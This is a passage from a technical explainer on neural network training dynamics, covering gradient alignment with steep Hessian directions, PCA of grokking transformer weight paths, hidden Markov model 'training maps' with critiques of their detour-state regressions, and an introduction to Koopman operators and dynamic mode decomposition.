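At lower learning rates, random batches have the same effect. In their version of the example, each step uses a loss that differs from L by either +100xy or −100xy, chosen at random. With η = 0.0001, the update for x is

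x ← 0.9x ± 0.01y

so x scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01y/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.023y. The steep part of the full gradient is then typically about 23 times the shallow part. In the digit network, the alignment disappeared soon after the researchers switched to full-batch training and returned when they switched back, although the two kinds of training follow nearly the same path through the weights. The direction of the gradient depended on very small displacements.

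### Three separate claims

Three claims about weight space are distinct, though researchers often treat them as one. All three hold for the quadratic, but not for the same direction.

| Claim | Test | Direction in the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients concentrate in few directions | Measure the share of each gradient in those directions | Steep |
| The path fits in few directions | Run PCA on the checkpoints | Shallow, with 99% of the variance |
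| Learning needs only few directions | Train again with updates restricted to them | Shallow |

Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how concentrated gradients are and inferred that learning needs few directions. Song and colleagues' experiments contradict that inference. They don't contradict Li and colleagues' results, because the principal components of the path are different directions from the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. Song and colleagues make the same point with an example where PCA of the path would find the shallow direction.

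The steep directions still matter. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training without the steep part from the first step often diverges at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts separately and finds that the steep part mainly affects training stability, while the remainder mainly affects speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds that suppressing the remainder also slows or stalls training when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

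Momentum and Adam, the optimiser family used to train most language models, already have higher effective learning rates outside the steep directions. In Song and colleagues' transformer, the effective learning rate of Adam with momentum averaged 0.0004 in the steep directions and 2.66 in the others.

Papers also use "bulk" for different sets of directions. Song and colleagues use it for all directions outside the top eigenvectors, and the loss falls in those directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how the final weights respond to changes in the starting weights. In its bulk, such changes pass through training almost unaltered, and training restricted to the bulk made no progress. Restricting training to either of two other subspaces, of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, did not significantly harm the final test loss.

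### Grokking transformers

Some recent work on weight paths in transformers studies grokking, where the networks are small enough to save checkpoints often. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97 and ran PCA on the path of each attention matrix. PC1 held 68–83% of the variance in the runs that grokked. Xu reports that this is 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. It isn't large, though, since a long random walk has 61% of its variance in PC1.

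Weight decay could account for some of the gap. With Xu's settings, it shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. Over 3,000 steps, about as long as the network took to grok addition, a weight with no gradient would fall to 5% of its starting value. Together, such weights would move in a straight line towards zero, which would raise PC1's share even if the network learned nothing. Weight decay can't be the only cause, because runs without it also had a fairly high PC1 share.

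Xu then suppressed the part of the gradient outside 16 principal directions. Partial suppression delayed grokking, and with full suppression none of 12 runs grokked. The 16 directions are two for each of the eight attention matrices, so full suppression also removes the whole gradient of the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output layer. The failure to grok is therefore not surprising, and doesn't by itself show that learning needs more directions than the path occupies. Retraining along components computed from all the weights, as Li and colleagues did, would be a cleaner test.

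The control with random directions is also weak. Partially suppressing the gradient outside 16 random directions had almost no effect, which Xu takes as evidence that the principal directions are special. But 16 random directions among 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so the suppression shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels that factor.

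In a companion paper, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained transformers with up to 2.2 million weights on three arithmetic tasks at once, then rebuilt the final weights from a few principal components of the same run's path. Two to six components were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that four to eight were enough for 90% test accuracy on every task. These results are less striking than they look, because in any run, the single direction from the starting weights to the final weights is enough to rebuild the final weights exactly.

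The explained variance needs a different baseline here because Xu subtracted the starting weights, rather than the average weights, from each checkpoint. PC1 then held 90–97% of the variation. A long random walk analysed the same way has 81% of its variation in the first component and 93% in the first three, while the transformers have more than 96% in the first three.

Xu also found that each matrix of weight changes was close to full rank. Capturing 90% of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm took about half of its singular values, and capturing 99% took 77–80%, close to the 51% and 77% needed for a square matrix of independent random numbers. Weight decay removes most of the random starting weights, so the change in each matrix includes the starting matrix with its sign reversed. The high rank may come from this rather than from the algorithm the network learned.

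*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the rank of the feed-forward layer's input weights in 29 grokking runs of a one-layer transformer. Every run fitted its training data within 250 steps, and generalisation began between about steps 6,500 and 21,000. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after generalisation began, whether that was early or late. Afterwards, 8 to 13 directions in that layer were enough to preserve the outputs. Imposing a low rank before the transition did not speed up grokking, and a penalty that pushed the layer towards low rank delayed it.

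## How does a hidden Markov model turn training metrics into a map of states?

A hidden Markov model (HMM) gives each checkpoint one of a few labels, while principal components place each checkpoint on a continuous path, and the researcher then has to look for stages in its bends. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023), Hu and colleagues fitted HMMs to runs that differed only in their random seed, to see where and how the runs separated.

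### States, transitions and emissions

Suppose a training run is always in one of two hidden states, early or late. At each new checkpoint, a run in the early state stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to the late state with probability 0.1. A run in the late state never leaves it. The researcher observes only a measurement, such as the size of the weights. Each state produces measurements from its own bell curve, called its Gaussian emission distribution. Here the early curve is centred on 1 and the late curve on −1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

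An HMM consists of the starting probabilities π, the transition probabilities A and the emission distributions N. The probability of a sequence of states s together with a sequence of measurements z is their product:

P(z, s) = π(s₁)·N(z₁; s₁) · Π_{t≥2} A(s_{t−1}, s_t)·N(z_t; s_t)

A measurement of −0.2 is closer to the late curve, and if both states were equally common, it would have an 83% probability of coming from the late state. Two short runs that both start in the early state show how much the measurements around it can change this probability.

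| Measurements at three checkpoints | Probability that the middle checkpoint is in the late state |
|---|---|
| 1.0, −0.2, −1.0 | 85% |
| 1.0, −0.2, 1.0 | 0.02% |

In the second run, the dip is almost certainly noise, because a run can't return from the late state. K-means clustering, which groups each point with the nearest centre and ignores the order of the points, would assign the middle checkpoint to the late state in both runs. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* favours an HMM over k-means for this reason.

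### Fourteen numbers in place of the weights

When each checkpoint has D measurements, each state needs D means and a covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together. The matrix contains D(D+1)/2 separate numbers, or about 1.3 billion per state if the measurements are the digit classifier's 50,890 weights. The calculation also needs the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist unless there are more checkpoints than weights. Forty runs with 1,000 checkpoints each would provide only 40,000.

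Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with 14 metrics, leaving out embeddings and normalisation layers.

| What the metrics describe | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Size and sparsity | L1 norm (sum of absolute values), L2 norm, ratio of L1 to L2 |
| Distribution of the weights | Mean, median, variance |
| Distribution of the biases | Mean, median, variance |
| Each matrix as a whole | Trace (sum of the diagonal), largest singular value, ratio of the two |
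| Singular values | Mean, variance |

The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is 1 for the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a lower ratio means sparser weights. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.

Reordering a layer's hidden neurons, with the matching change in the next layer, doesn't change the network's function. It also leaves 12 of the 14 metrics unchanged, all except the trace and its ratio to the largest singular value. But those 12 metrics also stay the same if the next layer isn't changed to match, which would usually ruin the network.

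The next step is to standardise each metric by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from up to the first 1,000 checkpoints. Otherwise, metrics with large values would have too much influence. Hu and colleagues did this separately for each run, which removes some of the information about how large a change was. If the L2 norm falls through 40, 30, 20 and 10 in one run and through 40, 38, 36 and 34 in another, the standardised values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both, so the HMM can't distinguish the 75% fall from the 15% fall.

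### Fitting the model and choosing the number of states

For each main task, Hu and colleagues collected 40 runs with different seeds and randomly split them, using 80% to fit the HMM and 20% for validation. The Baum-Welch algorithm does the fitting. It starts from a guess at all the probabilities, means and covariances, and uses them to work out how likely each checkpoint is to be in each state, given its whole run. It then re-estimates every parameter with those probabilities as weights. In the first run of the small table, the middle checkpoint counts 85% towards the late state and the last one counts fully, so the new late mean is

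(0.85 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−1.0)) / 1.85 = −0.63

The algorithm repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. No round makes the fit worse, but the result can depend on the initial guess.

The researcher has to choose the number of states. More states nearly always fit better, so Hu and colleagues picked the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p·log n − 2·log L

Here p is the number of free parameters, n is the number of checkpoints and L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model gives to the data. With 14 metrics and six states, the count is:

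- 5 starting probabilities, because the six must sum to 1;
- 30 transition probabilities, five for each state;
- 84 means;
- 630 covariance numbers, 105 for each state.

The six-state model has 749 parameters, 130 of which come from the sixth state. With 8,000 checkpoints, the BIC penalty is log 8,000, or about 9, per parameter, so adding the sixth state lowers BIC only if it raises log L by more than 584. The Akaike criterion, a common alternative, has a penalty of only 2 per parameter. Hu and colleagues preferred BIC because it favours simpler models, which are easier to interpret.

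They compared their HMM with k-means and with an HMM fitted only to the L2 norm. The table gives the number of states or clusters they selected for each using BIC. In sparse parities, the network must discover which three of 40 bits matter. The altered versions of the tasks make training more or less stable.

| Task | K-means | HMM, L2 norm only | HMM, 14 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 16 | 15 | 6 |
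| Modular addition, stabilised | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Sparse parities | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 images, destabilised | 16 | 15 | 5 |

K-means often ended up with 16 clusters, the most that Hu and colleagues allowed. They count the HMM's smaller numbers of states as an advantage. But the penalty on parameters also contributes to the difference, because a sixth state adds 130 parameters to an HMM with 14 metrics and only 13 with one metric.

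BIC can choose several states even when training has no stages, so the number it chooses isn't a count of real stages. Suppose a single metric rises in a straight line. An HMM has to approximate the line with flat segments. Doubling the number of segments halves the spread within each one and raises log L by about 0.69 per checkpoint. The benefit of extra states therefore grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, while BIC's penalty per parameter grows only with the logarithm of that number. For this line, BIC chooses 4 states with 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and 11 with 1,000. The number of states also varies between studies of the same task. ICLR Blogposts describes an HMM of a modular-addition run with three states, which roughly match memorising, generalising and converging, although the HMM had no access to the loss. Hu and colleagues' 40 runs of the same task, which used a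 smaller share of the data for training, gave six.

### Drawing the training map

The fitted HMM assigns each checkpoint of each run to a state. To draw the training map, Hu and colleagues make every state a node and draw an arrow for every transition that at least one run made. They leave out all other transitions, even those with a fitted probability above zero. With 40 runs, a transition that one run in a hundred makes has a 67% chance of being missing from the map.

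Each arrow from state j to state k has a label taken from the difference between the state means, μ_k − μ_j. For example, "L2 ↓ 0.59" means the average L2 norm is 0.59 standard deviations lower in the new state. Hu and colleagues standardised each run separately, so the unit is a run's own standard deviation.

Fourteen differences per arrow would be hard to read, so the map shows only the three most important metrics for each state. Hu and colleagues rank metrics by how much a change in each would alter the probability of being in state k given the measurements so far. They compute this as Σ_k⁻¹[i, i], the diagonal entry for metric i in state k's inverse covariance matrix. Nguyen Hung Quang pointed out a significant error in how an earlier version of the paper produced these labels, and the current version uses the fix Quang suggested.

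Hu and colleagues present the ranking formula as the derivative of the log of the bell curve, but that derivative is −[Σ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k)]_i, which is zero at the state's mean and grows with distance from it. The formula gives the size of the curvature, Σ_k⁻¹[i, i]. If only metric i moves away from the mean, by δ, the log falls by ½δ²·Σ_k⁻¹[i, i], so the formula measures how narrowly a state confines a metric.

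A metric can therefore rank highly without helping to distinguish two states. Suppose metric A has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 in both states, while metric B has a variance of 0.25 in both and means of −1 and 1. If the metrics are uncorrelated, A scores 100 and B scores 4, but only B distinguishes the states. The proof in the paper doesn't account for this because it treats the other states' likelihoods as constants, although they also change with the measurement. The arrow's label would at least show that A hardly changed.

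Strongly correlated metrics also score highly. Two metrics with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 score about 50 each, while an unrelated metric with variance 0.1 scores 10. Several of the 14 metrics, such as the L1 and L2 norms, are probably closely related, so a high rank for one of them may partly reflect this correlation.

### Bags of states and detour states

To connect the map with outcomes, Hu and colleagues reduce each run to the share of its checkpoints in each state. They call this a bag of states because it ignores their order. They use linear regression to predict each run's convergence time from these shares. Convergence time is the first point at which accuracy on unseen examples passes a threshold slightly below the maximum, such as 90% in modular addition. The shares come from the whole run, so the regression isn't a forecast.

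Suppose that three runs have ten checkpoints each and that C is the state they reach when they converge.

| Run | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Converges at checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 |

Convergence time is exactly 3 + 10 × (share in B). A detour state must have a positive regression coefficient, and some runs must converge without visiting it. B meets both conditions. Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting the coefficients only when the regression is statistically significant. This matters with 40 runs, because six shares unrelated to convergence time would still explain 13% of its variance on average.

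The definition does not show that a detour causes the delay. In the example, the fit is perfect because a run that converges late spends fewer checkpoints in C and more in the states before it. A close fit on real runs is still informative because it requires the HMM's states to line up with convergence even though the HMM doesn't use accuracy. To show that B slows training, a researcher would have to push runs into B or keep them out of it and see whether convergence time changes.

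The sign of a coefficient can also be ambiguous. The shares add up to 1, so adding 5 to every coefficient and subtracting 5 from the regression's constant term gives the same predictions. Only the differences between coefficients are fixed. For the destabilised image classifiers, all five coefficients in the paper are positive, although no run can increase its share of time in every state. The sign condition therefore excludes none of these states, and any state that some runs skip counts as a detour.

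Trajectory dissimilarity measures how much the runs' bags of states differ:

(2 / N(N−1)) · Σ_{i<j} W(p_i, p_j)

Here N is the number of runs, p_i holds the shares for run i, and W is the Wasserstein distance. W is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Turning run 1's shares into run 2's means moving 0.3 from C to B. If every pair of states is 1 apart, W is 0.3 for these two runs, and the average over the three pairs of runs is 0.33.

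Hu and colleagues do not specify the distance between two states. If a program calculated it from the state numbers, numbering B as 1 and C as 2 would give 0.3 for the first pair, but numbering C as 5 would give 1.2. The *Step By Step Guide*, which documents a software package for the method, warns that state numbers are only labels.

### What the assumptions rule out

In an HMM, the next state depends only on the present one. A run with a 99% chance of staying in its state at each checkpoint stays for 100 checkpoints on average, but the most likely length is one checkpoint, and 37% of stays last longer than 100. A stage that lasts about the same time in every run doesn't fit this pattern. A hidden semi-Markov model instead lets the chance of leaving depend on the time already spent in the state.

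The same assumption means that two runs in the same state have the same prospects, whatever happened before. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) compares checkpoints from 13 training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. Checkpoints that matched on loss, accuracy, training step or another single measure could go on to gain or lose different abilities. The study is small and matched checkpoints on one measure at a time, so it doesn't show that 14 metrics together would fail to predict these changes.

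The model assumes that measurements within a state scatter independently around a fixed mean, so a single state can't represent a steady drift. Weight norms usually change gradually, so the model has to represent their drift as a series of steps, as it does with the straight line. Hu and colleagues suggest trying an autoregressive HMM, in which each measurement also depends on the previous one. Other researchers have used autoregressive HMMs to divide videos of behaviour into segments.

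Discrete states also cannot represent a network that is partly memorising and partly generalising. If the HMM gives a checkpoint a 50% probability of being in each of two states, the checkpoint is assumed to be in one of them, but which one is uncertain. Switching linear dynamical systems add continuous variables and give each discrete state its own linear rule for how those variables change. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) surveys these models for brain recordings. In the recurrent version, which *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes, the chance of switching also depends on the current values of the continuous variables. That would suit a network that changes stage when its weight norm reaches some level, but both works are about brains rather than training runs.

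Most later work on training runs keeps these assumptions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) uses the 14 metrics and a Gaussian HMM with five states, the same number as *PolyPythias*. It fits one HMM to runs that used the same texts in different orders, so that the states mean the same thing in every run. The software package raises the number of metrics to 20 and lets the user choose which parts of the network to measure, but people still pick the metrics by hand.

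Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-picked metrics with principal components of the weights. According to ICLR Blogposts, weights typically have too many dimensions for PCA. Using the small dot-product matrix from the random-walk derivation avoids that problem. Guan trained classifiers on successive periods of dated posts and reviews, with ten seeds per period, and reordered the hidden neurons to match across seeds. Each classifier of posts had about 2.9 million weights. After PCA, Guan averaged the seeds for each period and fitted an HMM to the sequence of averages, assuming that the components were uncorrelated within each state to reduce the number of parameters. Each point in the sequence therefore came from separately trained networks, not from a checkpoint of one run.

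An HMM can divide even a smooth drift into states, so Guan also compared the HMM's states with the same number of roughly equal blocks of the timeline. The classifiers did better on data from periods in their own state than on data from other states, and this advantage was modestly larger for the HMM's states than for the equal blocks. A map of training needs the same control to show whether the HMM's states predict anything that equal stretches of training do not.

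However, Guan's model can't find forks or detours, because a sequence can only stay in its current state or move to the next one. Every sequence therefore has to pass through the states in the same order.

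## What have hidden Markov models shown about runs that take different routes?

Hu and colleagues used 40 runs of each network, enough to map which routes are common and which are rare. The runs split onto different routes in the two tasks with grokking but followed the same route in image classification. This pattern changed when the researchers altered how the networks were built and trained.

### Modular addition and sparse parities

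All 40 transformers that learned modular addition began in state 1 of the map, where they memorised the training examples before their routes separated.

| State entered after state 1 | Runs | Average epoch of convergence | Fall in L2 norm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,810 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 34 | 2,950 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 4 | 5,450 | 2.08 |

The runs reach a low loss on unseen pairs in state 3. Two runs went directly to state 3, most went through state 2, and the slowest went through state 5 and then state 2. Based on only two runs, Hu and colleagues conclude that the fastest runs had a fall in weight norm that was neither too small nor too large.

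The falls in the table are also less distinct than they look, because each is the difference between two state means and all the runs share the same means. In the model, every run that reaches state 3 therefore has the same net fall of 1.68. The fast runs make it in one move. Runs that go through state 2 fall by 0.59 and then by 1.09. The slowest, which go through state 5, overshoot with a fall of 2.08, rise by 1.49 and then fall by 1.09.

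Even the overshoot could partly reflect when each run generalised, because the researchers standardised each run separately. Suppose two runs of 100 checkpoints both have a norm of 40 until they generalise and 20 afterwards, but one generalises after 20 checkpoints and the other after 80. The early run has an average norm of 24 and a standard deviation of 8, so a norm of 40 becomes 2 and a norm of 20 becomes −0.5. The late run has an average of 36 and the same standard deviation, so 40 becomes 0.5 and 20 becomes −2. An HMM could put these runs in different states throughout, although their norms took the same two values. The real runs all started in the same state, so the distortion can't have been that large, but the gap between 1.68 and 2.08 is small enough that a lesser distortion could explain part of it. Standardising all the runs together would remove the problem.

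In the sparse parities task, a network with 128 hidden neurons learns from 1,000 random strings of bits. Fast runs go straight from state 2 to state 5, and slow runs stop in state 0 on the way. The L2 norm falls on the direct route and rises on the way to state 0. The norm also matters in modular addition, but there it falls on every route out of the first state.

Hu and colleagues connect these results to a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, who proposed that grokking happens because the weight norm is slow to reach a favourable range. Liu and colleagues got rid of grokking by holding the norm fixed during training, and produced it on new datasets by choosing a bad norm. Their experiments are better evidence than the maps that the norm affects the delay, because they set the norm themselves.

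### Image classifiers

All 40 runs of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 visited the same five states in the same order, and the L1 and L2 norms rose at every transition. The 40 runs of a small network on MNIST handwritten digits also followed a single path.

These maps show no forks, but they are weak evidence of stages. If a metric rises in a straight line through a whole run, its standardised values cover a range of √12, or 3.46. Cutting the run into five equal states makes the metric change by 3.46/5, or 0.69, at each transition. The twelve changes on the CIFAR-100 map range from 0.56 to 0.82 and average 0.74. The five states could therefore be slices of one smooth rise. If so, the shared order is not very informative either, because any run with a steadily rising norm must pass through the slices in the same order.

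Elgaar and Amiri treat the number of states more cautiously. In their language-model runs, five states scored best on both BIC and the Akaike criterion, out of a range of one to twenty. They use this number only to set how coarse the map is.

### Making training more or less stable

Image classification may have avoided forks only because people have spent years making its training stable. Hu and colleagues tested this by removing two standard parts of ResNet18, batch normalisation and residual connections, and training it again with 40 seeds. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output.

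Without them, the CIFAR-100 map splits at the first state. Twenty-nine runs moved to state 2 and took 3,530 steps to converge on average, while 12 moved to state 1 and took 7,260. (The numbers add up to 41 because a run can enter state 1, return to the start and then go to state 2.) The reported spread in convergence time was ±460 steps on the fast branch and ±3,010 on the slow one. The L1 norm fell slightly on the fast branch and rose on the slow one.

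The altered network was also much worse at the task. The convergence threshold depends on the best accuracy in each setup. It was 60% for the normal ResNet18 and 40% for the altered one, so the two networks' convergence times measure how long they took to reach different accuracies.

They also ran the opposite experiment on modular addition. They put back layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each example, and, according to the main text and appendix, cut the batch size from 2,048 examples to 256. A figure caption mentions a lower learning rate instead, but the appendix lists only one learning rate, 0.001. The new map is a straight line of three states, with memorising in the first and generalising in the second. The runs converged about 30 times faster.

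Part of that speed-up may come from how time is counted. The training set has 3,831 examples, so an epoch takes about two updates with the large batch and 15 with the small one. If the factor of 30 counts epochs, as the convergence times for the original runs do, the speed-up in updates is only about fourfold. Layer normalisation and the smaller batch were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the remaining speed-up.

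Together, the two experiments are good evidence that sensitivity to the seed depends on the training setup as well as the task. Hu and colleagues conjecture that grokking results from a sharp loss surface, which normalisation and small batches are thought to smooth, but they didn't measure sharpness in these runs.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that detour states slow training. Each change of setup affected convergence directly, and the researchers fitted a new HMM with new states to the new runs. Nobody tested whether runs in the original setup converge sooner when kept out of state 2.

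### What the regression measures

The regression predicts each run's convergence time from its bag of states, which is the share of its checkpoints in each state. R² is the proportion of variation in convergence time that the prediction accounts for, and dissimilarity measures how much the bags of states differ between runs.

| Setup | Forked map | R² | p-value | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
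| Modular addition | Yes | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 |
| Sparse parities | Yes | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Yes | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | No | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 |
| Handwritten digits | No | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 |

Hu and colleagues take this to show that the states predict convergence time very accurately when the map has forks. Much of that accuracy is built in, as in the previous section's three-run example. Suppose two runs have 100 checkpoints each, and C is the state they enter when they converge.

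| Run | Checkpoints in A | Checkpoints in B | Checkpoints in C | Converges at checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 71 |

Convergence time is 101 minus the number of checkpoints in C, which gives 21 for the first run and 71 for the second. The formula would still give 71 if the HMM had put all 70 of the second run's early checkpoints in A or spread them over ten states, so this result doesn't show that B delayed the run. Whenever the runs have equal length and the last state begins at convergence, the time spent outside that state determines the convergence time, whatever the earlier states mean.

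The coefficients for modular addition suggest something close to this happened. If convergence time is expressed as a fraction of the run, the formula gives a coefficient of 1 to every state before convergence and 0 to every state after it. The reported coefficients are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, which lie on the routes to low loss, and −0.20, −0.15 and 0.18 for states 3, 0 and 4. States 0 and 4 presumably come later.

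The coefficient of state 5, which Hu and colleagues call a detour, is slightly lower than that of state 1, which every run visits, so moving some of a run's time from state 1 to state 5 would hardly change its predicted convergence. The same goes for sparse parities, where the detour has a coefficient of 0.77 and the two states on the direct route have 0.98 and 1.13. "Detour" is also a misleading name for state 2 in modular addition, since at least 34 of the 40 runs went through it.

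The comparison between forked and unforked maps has a further weakness, because R² depends on how much convergence times vary between runs. Suppose the last state begins within about 100 epochs of convergence in every run. If convergence times have a standard deviation of 1,000 epochs, R² is 1 − 100²/1,000², or 0.99. If their standard deviation is 110 epochs, R² is only 0.17, although the last state begins just as close to convergence. The stabilised runs of modular addition gave a significant fit without any fork. For CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits, R² is no higher than the averages of 0.10 and 0.13 expected from 40 runs if the shares were unrelated to convergence.

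A high R² still means that the states are associated with convergence, but the best evidence that route and speed are related is the average convergence time for each route, which is also simpler than the regression. For example, one route averaged 1,810 epochs and another averaged 5,450.

Hu and colleagues agree that the regression isn't a forecast, although they write more loosely in their discussion that the map can sometimes "be used to predict the iteration in which models converge". A fair test of prediction would use only checkpoints saved before the fastest run converges, so that the shares could not include time spent in the final state.

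### Language models

Hu and colleagues also fitted an HMM to the MultiBERTs, five public training runs of the language model BERT. The map forks, with two runs on one branch and three on the other. The average weight moved in opposite directions on the two branches before settling at about the same value in all five runs. The paper's figure caption and text disagree about which branch went up first. The training loss fell at about the same rate in all five runs, so the loss alone would not have revealed the fork.

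It isn't clear whether that fork matters. The MultiBERTs differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the routes may be related to such differences but didn't test this. There is also little data. According to *PolyPythias*, the MultiBERTs release has only 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of these runs, or 140 in all, while an HMM with 14 metrics and four states has 491 parameters.

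*PolyPythias* is the larger test, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Its maps are straight lines, except where seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million weights, take a different route. Those two runs entered state 2 early, never made the usual move to state 3, and later went back to an earlier state. The spread of the singular values of their weight matrices rose sharply, then collapsed as their accuracy dropped. Both runs could also be identified without the map, because their loss had visible spikes and their final accuracy was unusually low. These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' claim that forks are associated with instability.

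The regression in *PolyPythias* predicts final accuracy instead of convergence time, which avoids the built-in relationship. But with ten runs and five states, even shares unrelated to accuracy would give an average R² of 4/9, or 0.44.

| Model size (weights) | R² | Average steps at which runs change state (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.75 | 5, 38, 72, 108 |
| 31 million | 0.64 | 7, 42, 69, 104 |
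| 70 million | 0.41 | 6, 28, 58, 94 |
| 160 million | 0.03 | 2, 18, 61, 100 |
| 410 million | 0.99 | 18, 35, 73, 114 (outliers left out) |

Only the value for the largest model stands out, and it depends almost entirely on the two outliers. *PolyPythias* lists ten numbers for this regression, of which only those of seeds 3 and 4 are negative. The paper calls them coefficients, but a regression on five states can't have ten. They are probably the predicted accuracy scores, since there is one per seed and they add up to zero. If so, seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variation to be explained.

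The steps in the table raise the same doubt as the CIFAR-100 map. Training lasted 143,000 steps, and after an initial 5,000 the smallest models spent 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps in the remaining four states. An HMM would produce such even lengths if it were slicing up a slow drift that all the seeds share. The transitions in the larger models are less regular, so slicing may not fully explain them.

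The researchers also applied HMMs fitted to small models to the checkpoints of the largest model. R² was 0.96 or 0.97 for three of the four small sizes and 0.18 for the smallest. Hu and colleagues had left open whether a map made from small models could be reused on large ones. These results begin to answer that question, but so far they show only that the small models' HMMs separate two badly damaged runs from eight healthy ones.

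Early warning didn't work. The outliers left the usual path long before their accuracy suffered, but when the researchers used only part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the computation, for a reliable prediction.

### How many seeds are enough

Hu and colleagues advise people who study training to use many seeds, because a rare route can be the most informative one. In their modular addition experiments, 34 of 40 runs left the first state the same way. If that 85% is the true share, a researcher with five seeds has a 44% chance of seeing only the common route and concluding that all runs leave the first state the same way. The chance of missing the direct route, which 5% of the runs took, is 77%.

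Forty seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how often rare routes occur. When 2 of 40 runs take a route, its true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. When none of 40 runs leaves the main path, as in the normal CIFAR-100 setup, up to about 7% of runs could still do so. With ten seeds per size, as in *PolyPythias*, that limit rises to 26%.

The instability that Hu and colleagues saw appeared early in training, so they propose checking a new setup by running a few seeds briefly and measuring how much they differ, instead of waiting for the final accuracy. In the destabilised ResNet18, however, 28 of 40 runs never entered the slow branch, so a check with three seeds would miss that branch about a third of the time.

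## Can a linear model predict or compare training runs?

A linear model can predict the weights at the next checkpoint, whereas a training map shows only which state usually follows which. The model multiplies a description of the network by a fixed matrix to get the description one step later, and repeating the multiplication gives a forecast of any length. Training rarely follows a linear rule, though, and whether the model works depends largely on how the researcher describes the network.

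### From a nonlinear rule to a linear one

Write the weights at step t as w(t) and one step of training as a map T, so that w(t+1) = T(w(t)). In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed how to study such a system by following functions of its state, which the field calls observables. A single weight is an observable, and so are the loss and the L2 norm. The Koopman operator U turns an observable g into a new one, whose value at w is the value that g will have one step later:

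(Ug)(w) = g(T(w))

U is linear even when the training step T isn't. The value of g + h after a step is the value of g after that step plus the value of h after it, so U(g + h) = Ug + Uh. The drawback is that U acts on functions of the weights, and there are infinitely many linearly independent functions of even a single weight.

An eigenfunction φ is an observable that every step multiplies by the same number λ, its eigenvalue. If the weights are a sum of such eigenfunctions, then

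w(t) = Σ_i λ_i^t · φ_i(w(0)) · v_i

Each v_i is a Koopman mode, a pattern in which the weights change together, written as a list with one number per weight. φ_i(w(0)) is the amount of that pattern in the starting weights. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves the pattern at every step, 0.99 halves it in 69 steps, and 1 leaves it unchanged. A pattern with an eigenvalue larger than 1 grows, and complex eigenvalues produce oscillations.

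### Fitting the rule to snapshots

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates the eigenvalues and modes from recorded weights. The snapshots w(0) to w(n−1) form the columns of a matrix Z, and w(1) to w(n), one step later, form the columns of Z′. DMD finds the matrix A that brings AZ as close as possible to Z′ by least squares:

A = Z′Z⁺

Here Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z, which equals the ordinary inverse when Z has one. The eigenvalues of A approximate Koopman eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors approximate the modes.

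Take a loss with curvatures 1 and 0.1, L = ½(x² + 0.1y²), and a learning rate of 0.5. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.5 and y by 0.95. A run from (1, 1) goes to (0.5, 0.95) and then to (0.25, 0.9025), so

Z = [ 1  0.5 ; 1  0.95 ], Z′ = [ 0.5  0.25 ; 0.95  0.9025 ], A = [ 0.5  0 ; 0  0.95 ]

Three snapshots recover the rule exactly, and it then gives the weights at any later step.

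Real weights don't line up with the curvatures so neatly. If the network's two weights are a = x + y and b = x − y, the same calculation gives

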